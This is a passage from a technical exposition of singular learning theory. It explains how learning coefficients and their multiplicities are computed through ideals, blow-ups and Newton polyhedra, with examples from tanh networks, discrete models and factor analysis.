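where $q$ is now the density of the inputs. Nobody would want to blow this up as it stands. In practice, one first replaces $K$ by a polynomial with the same $\lambda$ and $m$, and then resolves the polynomial.

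### The comparison rule

Suppose a function $H\ge0$ satisfies

$$c_1H(w)\le K(w)\le c_2H(w)$$

on $W$ for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. If $K(w)<\varepsilon$, then $H(w)<\varepsilon/c_1$, and if $H(w)<\varepsilon/c_2$, then $K(w)<\varepsilon$. The prior volumes therefore satisfy

$$V_H(\varepsilon/c_2)\le V_K(\varepsilon)\le V_H(\varepsilon/c_1).$$

Dividing $\varepsilon$ by a constant changes $\varepsilon^\lambda(\log\frac1\varepsilon)^{m-1}$ only by a constant factor in the limit, so $K$ and $H$ have the same $\lambda$ and $m$. We call functions that satisfy both inequalities comparable. If we know only that $H\le cK$, the coefficient of $H$ is still at most that of $K$.

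The inequalities need to hold only near $W_0$, because $K$ stays above a positive constant elsewhere. We can also check them near one optimal parameter at a time, and $H$ can differ between points. The global $\lambda$ is the smallest local coefficient, and $m$ is the largest multiplicity among the points that attain it.

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) proves the rule for $\lambda$ using the fact that $K^{-s}$ and $H^{-s}$ are integrable for the same $s$. The volume argument also gives $m$. These arguments establish only that $\lambda$ and $m$ are preserved. Doubling $K$, for example, multiplies the constant $C$ in the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, and computing the bounded term of the free energy and the singular fluctuation $\nu$ still requires the original log likelihood ratio.

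### Only the ideal matters

The useful choices of $H$ are sums of squares $f_1^2+\dots+f_r^2$ of analytic functions. The ideal generated by $f_1,\dots,f_r$ is the set of all combinations $h_1f_1+\dots+h_rf_r$ with analytic coefficients $h_i$. Suppose $g_1,\dots,g_s$ generate the same ideal. Each $g_j$ is then such a combination, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$g_j^2\le\left(h_1^2+\dots+h_r^2\right)\left(f_1^2+\dots+f_r^2\right).$$

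On a compact set, the first factor stays below a constant. Summing over $j$ bounds $\sum g_j^2$ by a multiple of $\sum f_i^2$, and exchanging the two lists gives the reverse bound. The two sums are therefore comparable, so $\lambda$ and $m$ depend only on the ideal. Lin built his method on this fact, which lets us replace awkward generators with simpler ones.

Take $f_1=x+y^2$ and $f_2=y+xy$ near the origin. Since $f_2=y(1+x)$ and $1+x$ is nonzero there, the ideal generated by $f_1$ and $f_2$ contains $y$. It therefore also contains $x=f_1-y\cdot y$. The ideal is $(x,y)$, so $f_1^2+f_2^2$ is comparable to $x^2+y^2$ and $\lambda=1$.

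Different ideals can still give comparable sums. The ideals $(x^2,y^2)$ and $(x^2,xy,y^2)$ differ, but $x^2y^2\le\frac12(x^4+y^4)$, so the extra generator $xy$ changes nothing.

### Regression with Gaussian noise

Consider a regression with noise of variance 1 whose true function belongs to the model. Let $h(x,w)$ be the model's function minus the true one, so that $K(w)=\frac12\mathbb{E}[h(x,w)^2]$. If $h$ is a polynomial in the inputs, write it as $\sum_\alpha c_\alpha(w)\,x^\alpha$, where each $x^\alpha$ is a monomial. Then

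$$K(w)=\frac12\,c(w)^\top G\,c(w),\qquad G_{\alpha\beta}=\mathbb{E}[x^\alpha x^\beta].$$

The matrix $G$ is the Gram matrix of the monomials and does not depend on $w$. For any vector $v$,

$$v^\top Gv=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_\alpha v_\alpha x^\alpha\Big)^2\Big],$$

which is positive unless the polynomial $\sum v_\alpha x^\alpha$ vanishes at almost every input. When the input density is positive on an open set, this happens only for $v=0$, so $G$ is positive definite. If $\mu_{\min}$ and $\mu_{\max}$ are its smallest and largest eigenvalues,

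$$\frac{\mu_{\min}}2\sum_\alpha c_\alpha(w)^2\;\le\;K(w)\;\le\;\frac{\mu_{\max}}2\sum_\alpha c_\alpha(w)^2 .$$

So $K$ is comparable to the sum of the squared coefficients, and we need to resolve the ideal that the $c_\alpha$ generate. The argument comes from Aoyagi (2025), *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, but the printed proof swaps the two eigenvalues.

The exact input density no longer appears in the simplified function, but it affects how tight the bounds are. For $x$ uniform between $-1$ and 1 and the monomials $x$ and $x^3$, the eigenvalues are about 0.017 and 0.46, so the upper bound is about 28 times the lower. This gap doesn't change $\lambda$, but it can affect how large a sample must be before $\lambda$ describes it well.

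### From infinitely many equations to finitely many

For a tanh network, $h$ is an infinite power series in $x$ with infinitely many coefficients. Here we need a fact from algebra: the ring of functions analytic near a given point is Noetherian, meaning that an increasing sequence of ideals in it must stop growing. Let $I_N$ be the ideal generated by all $c_\alpha$ of degree at most $N$ in $x$. From some $N$ onwards these ideals are equal, so every later coefficient is a combination of the earlier ones:

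$$c_\alpha(w)=\sum_{|\beta|\le N}r_{\alpha\beta}(w)\,c_\beta(w)\qquad\text{for }|\alpha|>N .$$

Substituting this into the series and collecting terms gives

$$h(x,w)=\sum_{|\beta|\le N}c_\beta(w)\,e_\beta(x,w),\qquad e_\beta(x,w)=x^\beta+\sum_{|\alpha|>N}r_{\alpha\beta}(w)\,x^\alpha .$$

Standard division theorems let us choose the $r_{\alpha\beta}$ no larger than a fixed multiple of the size of $c_\alpha$ near the point, so the new sums converge too.

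The $e_\beta$ are linearly independent as functions of $x$, because each contains its own monomial of degree at most $N$ and all its other terms have higher degree. Their Gram matrix is therefore positive definite at the chosen point and, by continuity, near it. The same eigenvalue argument then shows that $K$ is comparable to the finite sum $\sum_{|\beta|\le N}c_\beta^2$. Aoyagi's 2025 paper mentions this extension in one sentence.

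The Noetherian property guarantees that some $N$ works but does not give its value. For a particular model, we have to find an explicit relation among the coefficients.

### The ideals of tanh networks

The series $\tanh u=u-\frac13u^3+\frac2{15}u^5-\cdots$ contains only odd powers. For one unit and a true function of zero, the coefficients of $x$, $x^3$ and $x^5$ are $ab$, $-\frac13ab^3$ and $\frac2{15}ab^5$. Every coefficient is a multiple of the first, so they generate the ideal $(ab)$. This agrees with the earlier change of variable, which turned $K$ into exactly $a^2b^2$.

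For two units, $a_1\tanh(b_1x)+a_2\tanh(b_2x)$, the coefficients are nonzero multiples of

$$S_n=a_1b_1^{2n+1}+a_2b_2^{2n+1},\qquad n=0,1,2,\dots$$

Both $b_1^2$ and $b_2^2$ are roots of $t^2-(b_1^2+b_2^2)\,t+b_1^2b_2^2$, and therefore

$$S_{n+2}=(b_1^2+b_2^2)\,S_{n+1}-b_1^2b_2^2\,S_n .$$

Every $S_n$ is thus a combination of $S_0$ and $S_1$, and the ideal is

$$\left(a_1b_1+a_2b_2,\;\;a_1b_1^3+a_2b_2^3\right).$$

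Two polynomials have replaced the integral over the inputs, and resolving them by blow-ups gives Watanabe's coefficient of $\frac23$.

With $H$ units, the same argument gives a recurrence of length $H$, so the first $H$ odd powers are enough. Aoyagi (2008) notes in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory* that if the true function is itself a network with $r$ units, the first $H+r$ odd powers are enough. The paper also treats mixtures of normal distributions with known variance, which lead to ideals of the same kind but with all powers instead of only odd ones.

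The power series converges only for $|bx|<\pi/2$, but the two-unit ideal is correct for all $b_1$ and $b_2$. For fixed $x$, the ratio $\tanh(bx)/b$ depends only on $t=b^2$. Let $A+Bt$ be the straight line that agrees with this ratio at $t=b_1^2$ and $t=b_2^2$. Then $a_i\tanh(b_ix)=a_ib_i(A+Bb_i^2)$ for both units, and adding them gives

$$h=A\,S_0+B\,S_1 .$$

$A$ and $B$ are analytic in the parameters, even where $b_1^2=b_2^2$ and the line becomes a tangent. They are also linearly independent as functions of $x$, so the Gram matrix argument applies on the whole parameter set.

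Near $b_1=b_2=0$, the derivation uses little about tanh except that it is odd and that its first two odd coefficients are nonzero, so sine units give the same ideal. The result also depends on the inputs. If $x$ only takes the values 1 and $-1$, then $x$ and $x^3$ are the same function on the data, and only the equation $a_1\tanh b_1+a_2\tanh b_2=0$ remains. The learning coefficient then drops from $\frac23$ to $\frac12$.

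### Discrete models

Lin's main application is to models with finitely many outcomes. Let outcome $i$ have probability $p_i(w)$ under the model and $q_i>0$ in truth, and suppose the model contains the truth. The identity $K=\mathbb{E}[f+e^{-f}-1]$, which gave relatively finite variance, then reads

$$K(w)=\sum_iq_i\left(-\log t_i+t_i-1\right),\qquad t_i=\frac{p_i(w)}{q_i}.$$

Near $t=1$, the function $-\log t+t-1$ lies between two positive multiples of $(t-1)^2$. So near $W_0$, $K$ is comparable to $\sum_i(p_i(w)-q_i)^2$, and we can work with the ideal generated by the differences $p_i(w)-q_i$. These differences are often polynomials, while $K$ contains logarithms.

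For example, suppose a hidden fair coin shows $+1$ or $-1$, and two observers report it independently, with probabilities $(1+a)/2$ and $(1+b)/2$ of being right. Their reports agree with probability $(1+ab)/2$, and the four pairs of reports have probabilities $(1\pm ab)/4$. If the true reports are independent and fair, each difference $p_i-q_i$ is $\pm ab/4$. These differences generate the ideal $(ab)$, the same ideal as for the one-unit network.

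The condition $q_i>0$ is necessary. Suppose the model's coin lands heads with probability $w^2$ and the true coin never lands heads. Then $K=-\log(1-w^2)\approx w^2$ near $w=0$, so $\lambda=\frac12$, whereas the sum of squared differences, $2w^4$, would give $\lambda=\frac14$.

### Regular models with a singular parametrisation

The discrete case is an instance of a more general reduction, which Graziani quotes from Lin's thesis. Many singular models are regular models whose natural parameter $u$ is a function $u(w)$ of other parameters. If the divergence $K$ has a positive definite Hessian in $u$ at the true value $u_0$, then $K$ is comparable to $|u(w)-u_0|^2$. The set of parameters that $u$ maps to $u_0$ is called the fibre, and the components of $u(w)-u_0$ generate the fibre ideal.

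Graziani uses this ideal to study networks with polynomial activations and finds that the set of functions such a network can represent may have singular points that don't affect $\lambda$. A normal distribution in the plane whose mean moves along a curve illustrates this. With mean $(t^2-1,\,t^3-t)$, the curve crosses itself at the origin, but the crossing has no effect on $\lambda$ because the two branches reach it at well-separated parameter values, $t=1$ and $t=-1$. Both components are multiples of $t^2-1$, which passes through zero with nonzero slope at each of these values, so $\lambda=\frac12$, as in a regular model with one parameter. With mean $(t^2,t^3)$, the curve has a cusp at the origin, the ideal is $(t^2)$, and $\lambda=\frac14$.

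All of these reductions assume that the model contains the true distribution. Watanabe gives an example where it doesn't, in which the model's means form a curve that follows a circle around the true mean. The difference from the best mean generates the ideal $(a)$, which would put the pole of $\zeta$ at $-\frac12$, but the pole is actually at $-\frac14$.

### Sums, products and changes of coordinates

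Lin proves two rules for problems that split into separate variables. Let $K_1(x)$ have learning coefficient $\lambda_1$ and multiplicity $m_1$, let $K_2(y)$ have $\lambda_2$ and $m_2$, and let the prior be a product of a function of $x$ and a function of $y$.

For $K=K_1+K_2$, the integral of $e^{-nK}$ factorises into the two separate integrals. The powers of $n$ add, and so do the powers of $\log n$:

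$$\lambda=\lambda_1+\lambda_2,\qquad m=m_1+m_2-1 .$$

For $K=K_1K_2$, the zeta function factorises instead. Its largest pole is the larger of the two factors' largest poles, so $\lambda=\min(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)$. The multiplicity is that of the factor with the smaller coefficient, or $m_1+m_2$ if the coefficients are equal. The simplest example with equal coefficients is $a^2b^2$.

An analytic change of coordinates with an analytic inverse multiplies the prior by a smooth positive factor and does not change $\lambda$ or $m$. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that the map need not be analytic, as long as it and its inverse stretch distances by at most a constant factor. A blow-up does not meet this condition because its Jacobian vanishes on the exceptional divisor, so we have to keep that Jacobian as part of the prior.

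If $c$ equations have linearly independent gradients at a point, they can serve as coordinates there. $K$ is then comparable to $w_1^2+\dots+w_c^2$, so the sum rule gives $\lambda=c/2$ and $m=1$, however many other parameters the model has.

Factor analysis, which explains the correlations among observed variables by a few hidden factors, uses all of these rules. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, start from the equations that set the model's covariance matrix equal to the true one. Take $s\ge3$ observed variables, one factor with loadings $v_1,\dots,v_s$, noise variances $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_s$, and a diagonal true covariance matrix with entries $\sigma_{ii}$. The equations are

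$$\psi_i+v_i^2-\sigma_{ii}=0,\qquad v_iv_j=0\quad(i<j).$$

Replacing the coordinate $\psi_i$ with $\psi_i'=\psi_i+v_i^2-\sigma_{ii}$ is a change of variables with Jacobian 1, and it turns the first group of equations into $\psi_i'=0$. These $s$ equations don't involve the loadings, so they contribute $s/2$ to the learning coefficient.

For the products $v_iv_j$, we blow up the origin by setting $v_1=u$ and $v_j=uv_j'$. The products with $v_1$ become $u^2v_j'$, and the other products are multiples of these. The ideal is therefore $u^2$ times $(v_2',\dots,v_s')$, with Jacobian $u^{s-1}$. In the sum of squares, the factor $u^4$ has coefficient $s/4$, and the remaining sum of $s-1$ squares has coefficient $(s-1)/2$. The product rule takes the smaller value, $s/4$, and the other charts give the same value by symmetry. In total $\lambda=\frac34s$, which matches Drton and colleagues' value, whereas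 half the number of parameters, $2s$, would be $s$.

### Two conventions in print

Published thresholds can differ by a factor of two for the same $\lambda$. Lin defines the threshold of an ideal with the exponent $-z/2$ on the sum of squares, so the ideal $(f)$ has the threshold of $|f|$, which is twice that of $f^2$. Aoyagi uses the sum of squares itself. Papers also differ in the sign of $z$.

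| Convention | Integral | Pole nearest zero | Value for $(ab)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe, for $K$ | $\int K^z\varphi\,dw$ | $-\lambda$ | $-\frac12$ |
| Lin, for $K$ | $\int K^{-z}\varphi\,dw$ | $\lambda$ | $\frac12$ |
| Aoyagi, for ideals | $\int(\sum f_i^2)^{-z}\varphi\,dw$ | $\lambda$ | $\frac12$ |
| Lin, Graziani, and Drton and colleagues, for ideals | $\int(\sum f_i^2)^{-z/2}\varphi\,dw$ | $2\lambda$ | $1$ |

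The multiplicity is 2 in every row. *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection* (Aoyagi, 2019) has an extra factor of 2 in the exponent over the complex numbers, where the integral uses $|f|^{2z}$ instead of the $|f|^z$ used over the reals. The convention in any paper on real thresholds can be checked with the ideal generated by a single coordinate. If its threshold is 1, $\lambda$ is half the paper's value for an ideal.

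## Blowing up by hand: worked examples

With polynomial generators in place of an integral over the data, we can resolve a small model on paper. The calculation is a loop:

1. Pick an optimal parameter and a centre through it, and choose coordinates in which the centre is $x_1=\dots=x_r=0$.
2. Substitute in each of the $r$ charts. In chart $i$, rewrite the Jacobian from the earlier steps in the new variables, then multiply it by $x_i^{r-1}$.
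3. Factor the largest common monomial out of the generators.
4. Test every point of the exceptional divisor that maps to the chosen parameter. The ideal passes at a point if one of the generators left after factoring is nonzero there.
5. Where the test fails, choose a new centre and repeat. Where it passes, the ideal is a monomial $u^k$, so $K$ is comparable to $u^{2k}$. Record $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$ for each coordinate with $k_j>0$.
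6. Take the smallest ratio over all charts, all points and all optimal parameters.

For a single function, the test in step 4 is slightly different. The factors that vanish at the point, including those of the Jacobian, must have linearly independent gradients. Fadinger-Held and Windisch use the inverse function theorem to prove that such factors can serve as coordinates.

Symmetry usually shortens step 6. Drton and colleagues quote a rule from Aoyagi that if the generators are homogeneous in some of the variables and the prior is positive, the smallest coefficient occurs where those variables are all zero.

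Take $K=(x^2+y^2)z^2$ first. The factor $x^2+y^2$ is the obstacle, so we blow up the line $x=y=0$. With $x=u$, $y=uv$,

$$K=u^2z^2(1+v^2),\qquad\text{Jacobian }u .$$

The ratio is $(1+1)/2=1$ for $u$ and $\frac12$ for $z$. The other chart is the same with $x$ and $y$ exchanged, so $\lambda=\frac12$ and $m=1$. The smaller ratio comes from the plane $z=0$, so the line $x=y=0$ does not affect $\lambda$ or $m$.

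For $c$ independent equations, blowing up their common zero set gives $u^2$ times a positive factor, with Jacobian $u^{c-1}$, which confirms $\lambda=c/2$.

### Two tanh units, target zero

The network $a_1\tanh(b_1x)+a_2\tanh(b_2x)$ with a true function of zero has the ideal $(a_1b_1+a_2b_2,\ a_1b_1^3+a_2b_2^3)$, which came from the recurrence among its power series coefficients. Both generators are homogeneous in the $a$'s and in the $b$'s, so the origin attains the minimum. Subtracting $b_1^2$ times the first generator from the second gives a more convenient pair:

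$$a_1b_1+a_2b_2,\qquad a_2b_2(b_2^2-b_1^2).$$

**First blow-up, centre $b_1=b_2=0$.** Put $b_1=s$ and $b_2=st$. Exchanging the two units turns this chart into the other one. The generators become $s(a_1+a_2t)$ and $s^3a_2t(t^2-1)$. Now use $c=a_1+a_2t$ as a coordinate instead of $a_1$, which has Jacobian 1, and write $R=a_2t(t^2-1)$. The ideal is

$$s\cdot(c,\ s^2R),\qquad\text{Jacobian }s .$$

Both generators in parentheses vanish at $s=c=0$, so the test fails there.

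**Second blow-up, centre $s=c=0$.** In the chart $s=cs'$ the ideal is $c^2s'\cdot(1,\ cs'^2R)$, which is just $(c^2s')$, with Jacobian $c^2s'$. That chart is finished. In the chart $c=sc'$ we get

$$s^2\cdot(c',\ sR),\qquad\text{Jacobian }s^2 .$$

**Third blow-up, centre $s=c'=0$.** The chart $s=c's'$ gives the ideal $(c'^3s'^2)$ with Jacobian $c'^3s'^2$, and is finished. The chart $c'=sc''$ gives

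$$s^3\cdot(c'',\ R),\qquad\text{Jacobian }s^3 .$$

$R$ vanishes at $a_2=0$, $t=0$ and $t=\pm1$. Near any point, it is a nonvanishing factor times a product of at most two coordinates, $a_2$ and $\tau$, where $\tau$ is $t$, $t-1$ or $t+1$. Blowing up $c''=a_2=0$ gives normal crossings in one chart and leaves the ideal $s^3a_2\cdot(c''',\tau)$ in the other, with Jacobian $s^3a_2$. Blowing up $c'''=\tau=0$ in that second chart gives normal crossings there too.

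| Divisor | Power in $K$ | Power in the Jacobian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E_1$, from $b_1=b_2=0$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $E_2$, from $s=c=0$ | 4 | 2 | 3/4 |
| $E_3$, from $s=c'=0$ | 6 | 3 | 2/3 |
| $E_4$, from $c''=a_2=0$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $E_5$, from $c'''=\tau=0$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Only $E_3$ attains the minimum, so $\lambda=\frac23$ and $m=1$. This is Watanabe's 1999 coefficient, a third of the regular value $d/2=2$.

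A shorter calculation shows where the $\frac23$ comes from. At a parameter with $b_1=b_2=0$ and generic $a_1,a_2$, the first generator has a nonzero gradient and can replace $b_2$ as a coordinate, which we call $c$. The second generator then reduces to a nonzero multiple of $b_1^3$. So $K$ is comparable to $c^2+b_1^6$, and the sum rule gives $\frac12+\frac16=\frac23$. This only shows that $\lambda$ is at most $\frac23$, and we needed the blow-ups to rule out a smaller value where $a_1=0$, $a_2=0$ or $a_1=\pm a_2$.

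### Checking the answer by volume

Let $\delta=\sqrt\varepsilon$, and suppose $b_1$ and $b_2$ are both of size about $s$. Such pairs $(b_1,b_2)$ fill an area of about $s^2$. For $s>\delta$, the condition $|a_1b_1+a_2b_2|<\delta$ confines $(a_1,a_2)$ to a strip of width about $\delta/s$, so the total volume is about $s^2\cdot\delta/s=s\delta$.

On this strip the second generator is at most of order $s^3$. If $s<\delta^{1/3}$ it is automatically small enough, and the volume $s\delta$ grows with $s$. If $s>\delta^{1/3}$, the second condition keeps only a fraction of about $\delta/s^3$ of the strip, up to a logarithm, so the volume falls roughly like $\delta^2/s^2$. The peak is at $s\approx\delta^{1/3}$, and the total is of order

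$$\delta\cdot\delta^{1/3}=\delta^{4/3}=\varepsilon^{2/3}.$$

The contributions shrink by a constant factor each time $s$ halves or doubles away from the peak, so their sum has no logarithmic factor, which agrees with $m=1$.

### Any number of tanh units

For $H$ units with one input, one output and a target of zero,

$$\lambda=\frac{H+i^2+i}{4i+2},\qquad i=\lfloor\sqrt H\rfloor .$$

The result comes from Aoyagi and Watanabe's *Resolution of Singularities and the Generalization Error with Bayesian Estimation*. It is also a special case of a theorem in Aoyagi's 2008 paper, which allows several outputs and nonzero targets. At $H=1$ we have $i=1$ and $\lambda=\frac36=\frac12$, as for $a^2b^2$. At $H=2$ we again have $i=1$, and $\lambda=\frac46=\frac23$.

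Aoyagi's proof combines repeated blow-ups with a toric resolution, a change of coordinates by monomials. It starts by making the equations triangular, as we did when we subtracted $b_1^2$ times the first generator. The volume argument also extends, and it explains the odd-looking formula. If all the $b$'s are of size $s$, they occupy a volume of about $s^H$, and the successive equations $\sum_k a_kb_k^{2n+1}=0$ have sizes $s,s^3,s^5,\dots$ Suppose the first $j$ of these exceed $\delta$. They restrict the $a$'s by a factor of

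$$\frac{\delta}{s}\cdot\frac{\delta}{s^3}\cdots\frac{\delta}{s^{2j-1}}=\frac{\delta^j}{s^{j^2}},$$

which leaves a volume of $\delta^js^{H-j^2}$. This grows with $s$ as long as $j^2<H$. The peak therefore comes just before equation number $i+1$ starts to matter, at $s=\delta^{1/(2i+1)}$. Substituting this value with $j=i$ gives the exponent in the formula, once we halve it to pass from $\delta$ to $\varepsilon$.

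When $H$ is a perfect square, the volume does not depend on $s$ over a range of scales. The number of times $s$ can be halved within that range is proportional to $\log\frac1\delta$, which suggests $m=2$ and matches the double pole at $H=1$. This count includes only parameters whose $b$'s have similar sizes and are well separated, so by itself it proves only an upper bound on $\lambda$.

When $H$ is a perfect square, the formula simplifies to $\lambda=\sqrt H/2$. A network with 100 units therefore has $\lambda=5$, compared with 100 for half the number of parameters. At realistic sample sizes, however, a network this wide may be far from the limit that $\lambda$ describes.

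### Where hand calculations go wrong

Most mistakes omit one or more ratios from the list. Every correctly computed ratio is an upper bound on $\lambda$, because the parameters near a typical point of the corresponding divisor contribute a volume of that order. An incomplete list therefore gives a value that is either too large or, by luck, correct.

The simplest mistake is to miss a chart. For $K=(y^2-x^3)^2$, the chart $x=\tilde u\tilde v$, $y=\tilde v$ reaches normal crossing form after one blow-up and gives $\frac12$. The true value, $\frac5{12}$, comes from the other chart. One sign of this mistake is that the answer changes when one relabels the variables.

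It is just as easy to look only at the origin of a chart. Tilt the cusp to $f=(y-x)^2-x^3$ and blow up with $x=u$, $y=uv$:

$$f=u^2\left((v-1)^2-u\right),\qquad\text{Jacobian }u .$$

At $u=v=0$ the bracket equals 1 and $K=f^2$ appears to have $\lambda=\frac12$. The problem is at $v=1$, where the bracket vanishes along a parabola tangent to the divisor. Any leftover factor such as $v-1$ should be checked where it vanishes.

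One can also resolve correctly at the wrong optimal parameter. Suppose the true function is a single unit $a_*\tanh(b_*x)$, with $a_*$ and $b_*$ nonzero, and the model has two units. The obvious optimum matches one unit to the truth and sets both weights of the other to zero. The ideal there is $(a_1-a_*,\ b_1-b_*,\ a_2b_2)$, so the coefficient is $\frac32$. But the two units can also share the work, with $b_1=b_2=b_*$ and $a_1+a_2=a_*$. Writing $\beta_i=b_i-b_*$, the equations are

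$$a_1+a_2=a_*,\qquad a_1\beta_1+a_2\beta_2=0,\qquad a_1\beta_1^2+a_2\beta_2^2=0 .$$

For nonzero $a_1$ and $a_2$, the first two can serve as coordinates, and the third reduces to a multiple of $\beta_1^2$. The sum is $\frac12+\frac12+\frac14=\frac54$, the global value. Aoyagi's theorem gives both numbers. It expresses the coefficient at a parameter as a sum over groups of units whose hidden weights agree up to sign.

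Stopping early, like missing a chart, leaves only an upper bound on $\lambda$. After two blow-ups, the tanh calculation had produced the ratios 1 and $\frac34$, but $\lambda$ is smaller than $\frac34$. The ideal was then $s^2\cdot(c',sR)$, and it needed another blow-up because both remaining generators vanish at $s=c'=0$. Sometimes only a bound is available. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives a bound instead of an exact value in order to cover any numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs, and any analytic activation function that vanishes at zero.

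Forgetting the Jacobian shifts the answer in the opposite direction. Without it, $c$ independent equations would give $\frac12$ for every $c$, which violates the lower bound of half the Hessian's rank. In $(x^2+y^2)z^2$ the omission leaves $\lambda$ correct but changes $m$ from 1 to 2. A more common form of this mistake is to multiply by the new Jacobian without rewriting the old one in the new coordinates. In the second tanh blow-up, the old Jacobian $s$ becomes $cs'$ in the chart $s=cs'$. Leaving out that $c$ gives $E_2$ a ratio of $\frac12$ in this chart and $\frac34$ in the other. Comparing charts reveals the mistake, because a divisor must have the same pair of exponents in every chart where it appears.

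A computed $\lambda$ can be checked without any charts. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, lists the rule that $\lambda$ is strictly below $d/2$ whenever the Hessian is degenerate at an optimal parameter where the prior is positive. If such a parameter lies in the interior of $W$, a result of $d/2$ or more means the calculation contains a mistake.

### Factor analysis

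In November 2025 Drton and colleagues applied these methods to factor analysis with $p$ observed variables and $k$ factors. For a typical covariance matrix that needs only $r\le k$ factors, they state

$$\lambda=\frac{p(k+2)+r(p-k+1)}{4},\qquad m=1 .$$

When $r=0$, the true covariance matrix is diagonal. The $p$ noise variances contribute $p/2$ to $\lambda$, and the other equations hold when the rows of the $p\times k$ loading matrix are orthogonal to one another. These equations are quadratic in the $pk$ loadings, so blowing up the origin takes a factor $u^2$ out of the ideal, with Jacobian $u^{pk-1}$ and ratio $pk/4$. By induction on $k$, the ideal left in the chart has coefficient $(p-1)(k+1)/4$, which is larger than $pk/4$ exactly when $k\le p-2$. In that case the product rule gives $\lambda=p/2+pk/4$, which agrees with the formula.

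For larger $r$, the argument uses coordinates that split the loading matrix into a part for the $r$ real factors and a part for the $k-r$ surplus ones. The real factors contribute as in a regular model. The surplus factors contribute at most as much as $k-r$ factors would in a model of $p-r$ variables whose true covariance matrix is diagonal. Adding the two contributions gives the formula as an upper bound.

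The proof of equality has a gap. It replaces the difference between each noise variance and its true value with a square, so it covers only parameters where no variance is below its true value. The volume of this part of the parameter space gives only an upper bound on $\lambda$. The formula fails for $p=3$, $k=2$, $r=1$, where it gives $\frac72$. A symmetric $3\times3$ matrix has only six independent entries, so $\lambda$ can be at most $\frac62=3$, and a separate calculation in the same paper gives the correct value, 3.

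The paper uses separate arguments to prove the formula for $r=0$ and $r=1$ when $k\le p-2$, and for $r=k$ when the model has no more effective parameters than the covariance matrix has entries. With ten variables and three factors, for example, $\lambda$ is 12.5 if the truth has no factors, 14.5 if it has one and 18.5 if it has three, whereas BIC would use 18.5 in all three cases.

The word "typical" also matters. For one factor and $p\ge3$, the coefficient is $p$ if more than two true loadings are nonzero, and $3p/4$ if at most one is. If exactly two are nonzero, say $v_1$ and $v_2$ with product $\sigma_{12}$, the ideal contains

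$$v_2\,(v_1v_i)-v_i\,(v_1v_2-\sigma_{12})=\sigma_{12}v_i\qquad(i\ge3).$$

So all the other loadings must be zero, which leaves $p-1$ independent equations in addition to the $p$ for the variances, and $\lambda=p-\frac12$. Low-rank matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a matrix, also divides into cases. Wang and Yang (2026) use blow-ups in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* to find several regimes with different coefficients.

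### Exceptional singularities

Graziani's 2026 calculation does not use blow-ups. He considers networks whose activation function is a power, observed with Gaussian noise. Some singular points of the set of polynomials these networks can compute arise because the network has a redundant or inactive unit. The exceptional singular points arise only from parameters that use the whole architecture.

Let $d$ be the number of parameters minus the dimension of the network's symmetry group, which consists mainly of rescalings that leave the output unchanged. At a parameter that uses the whole architecture, the derivative of the map from parameters to polynomials has rank at most $d$. Graziani calls such a parameter good if the rank equals $d$. He proves that $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$ at an exceptional singularity if every real parameter that produces it is good.

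By the constant rank theorem, there are coordinates near a good parameter in which the map is the projection $(x_1,\dots,x_D)\mapsto(x_1,\dots,x_d,0,\dots,0)$, where $D$ is the number of parameters. The ideal is then $(x_1,\dots,x_d)$, so the rule for independent equations applies. If some parameter in the interior of the domain is not good, the upper bound from the rank gives $\lambda<d/2$.

Checking the hypothesis requires knowing the whole set of parameters that produce the singular polynomial. Graziani knows this set for one network with $d=8$. Up to symmetry, three parameters produce its exceptional singularity, and all three are good, so $\lambda=4$ and $m=1$, the same as at a typical point. For another family he knows some good parameters but not the full set, so he can conclude only that $\lambda\le d/2$.

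## Reading the coefficient from a Newton polyhedron

Blowing up by hand takes several charts even for two tanh units. For many polynomials we can skip the charts and read $\lambda$ and $m$ from the exponents alone. Alexander Varchenko introduced this method in 1976 to estimate oscillating integrals.

### The polyhedron and the diagonal

Move an optimal parameter to the origin and expand $K$ there as a power series. Each monomial $w_1^{\alpha_1}\cdots w_d^{\alpha_d}$ that occurs gives a point $\alpha$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$. The Newton polyhedron of $K$ is the convex hull of these points and of everything above them, meaning all points we reach by increasing some of the coordinates. Now follow the diagonal $(t,\dots,t)$ from the origin until it enters the polyhedron. The value of $t$ at that point is the Newton distance $\ell$, and the rule is

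$$\lambda=\frac1\ell,\qquad m=\text{codimension of the smallest face that contains }(\ell,\dots,\ell).$$

The rule assumes that the origin lies inside $W$ and that the prior is positive there. It holds if $K$ is a sum of squares of monomials and, more generally, if $K$ is non-degenerate. Each bounded face has a face polynomial, which consists of the terms of $K$ whose exponents lie on that face. $K$ is non-degenerate if no face polynomial vanishes together with all its first derivatives at a point whose coordinates are all nonzero.

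The test for non-degeneracy is simpler when $K$ is a divergence. Each face polynomial is a limit of rescaled copies of $K$, so it is never negative, and its derivatives vanish at its zeros. $K$ is therefore non-degenerate exactly when its face polynomials have no zeros outside the coordinate hyperplanes.

For $a^2b^2$, the polyhedron is a quadrant with its corner at $(2,2)$. The diagonal enters at the corner, which has codimension 2, so $\lambda=\frac12$ and $m=2$. For $a^2b^4$, the corner is $(2,4)$ and the diagonal enters at $(4,4)$, on an edge, so $\lambda=\frac14$ and $m=1$. Both answers match the volumes computed at the start.

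The polyhedron of an ideal contains the exponents of all its generators. Squaring the generators doubles their exponents, so $\lambda=1/(2\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the distance for the ideal. For the products $v_iv_j$ from factor analysis with one factor and $s\ge3$ variables, the average of the exponent vectors is $(\frac2s,\dots,\frac2s)$, and the coordinates of every point in the polyhedron add up to at least 2. So $\ell=\frac2s$ and $\lambda=\frac s4$, which matches the value found earlier with a blow-up.

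### Why the rule works

A toric blow-up is a map whose charts are monomial substitutions,

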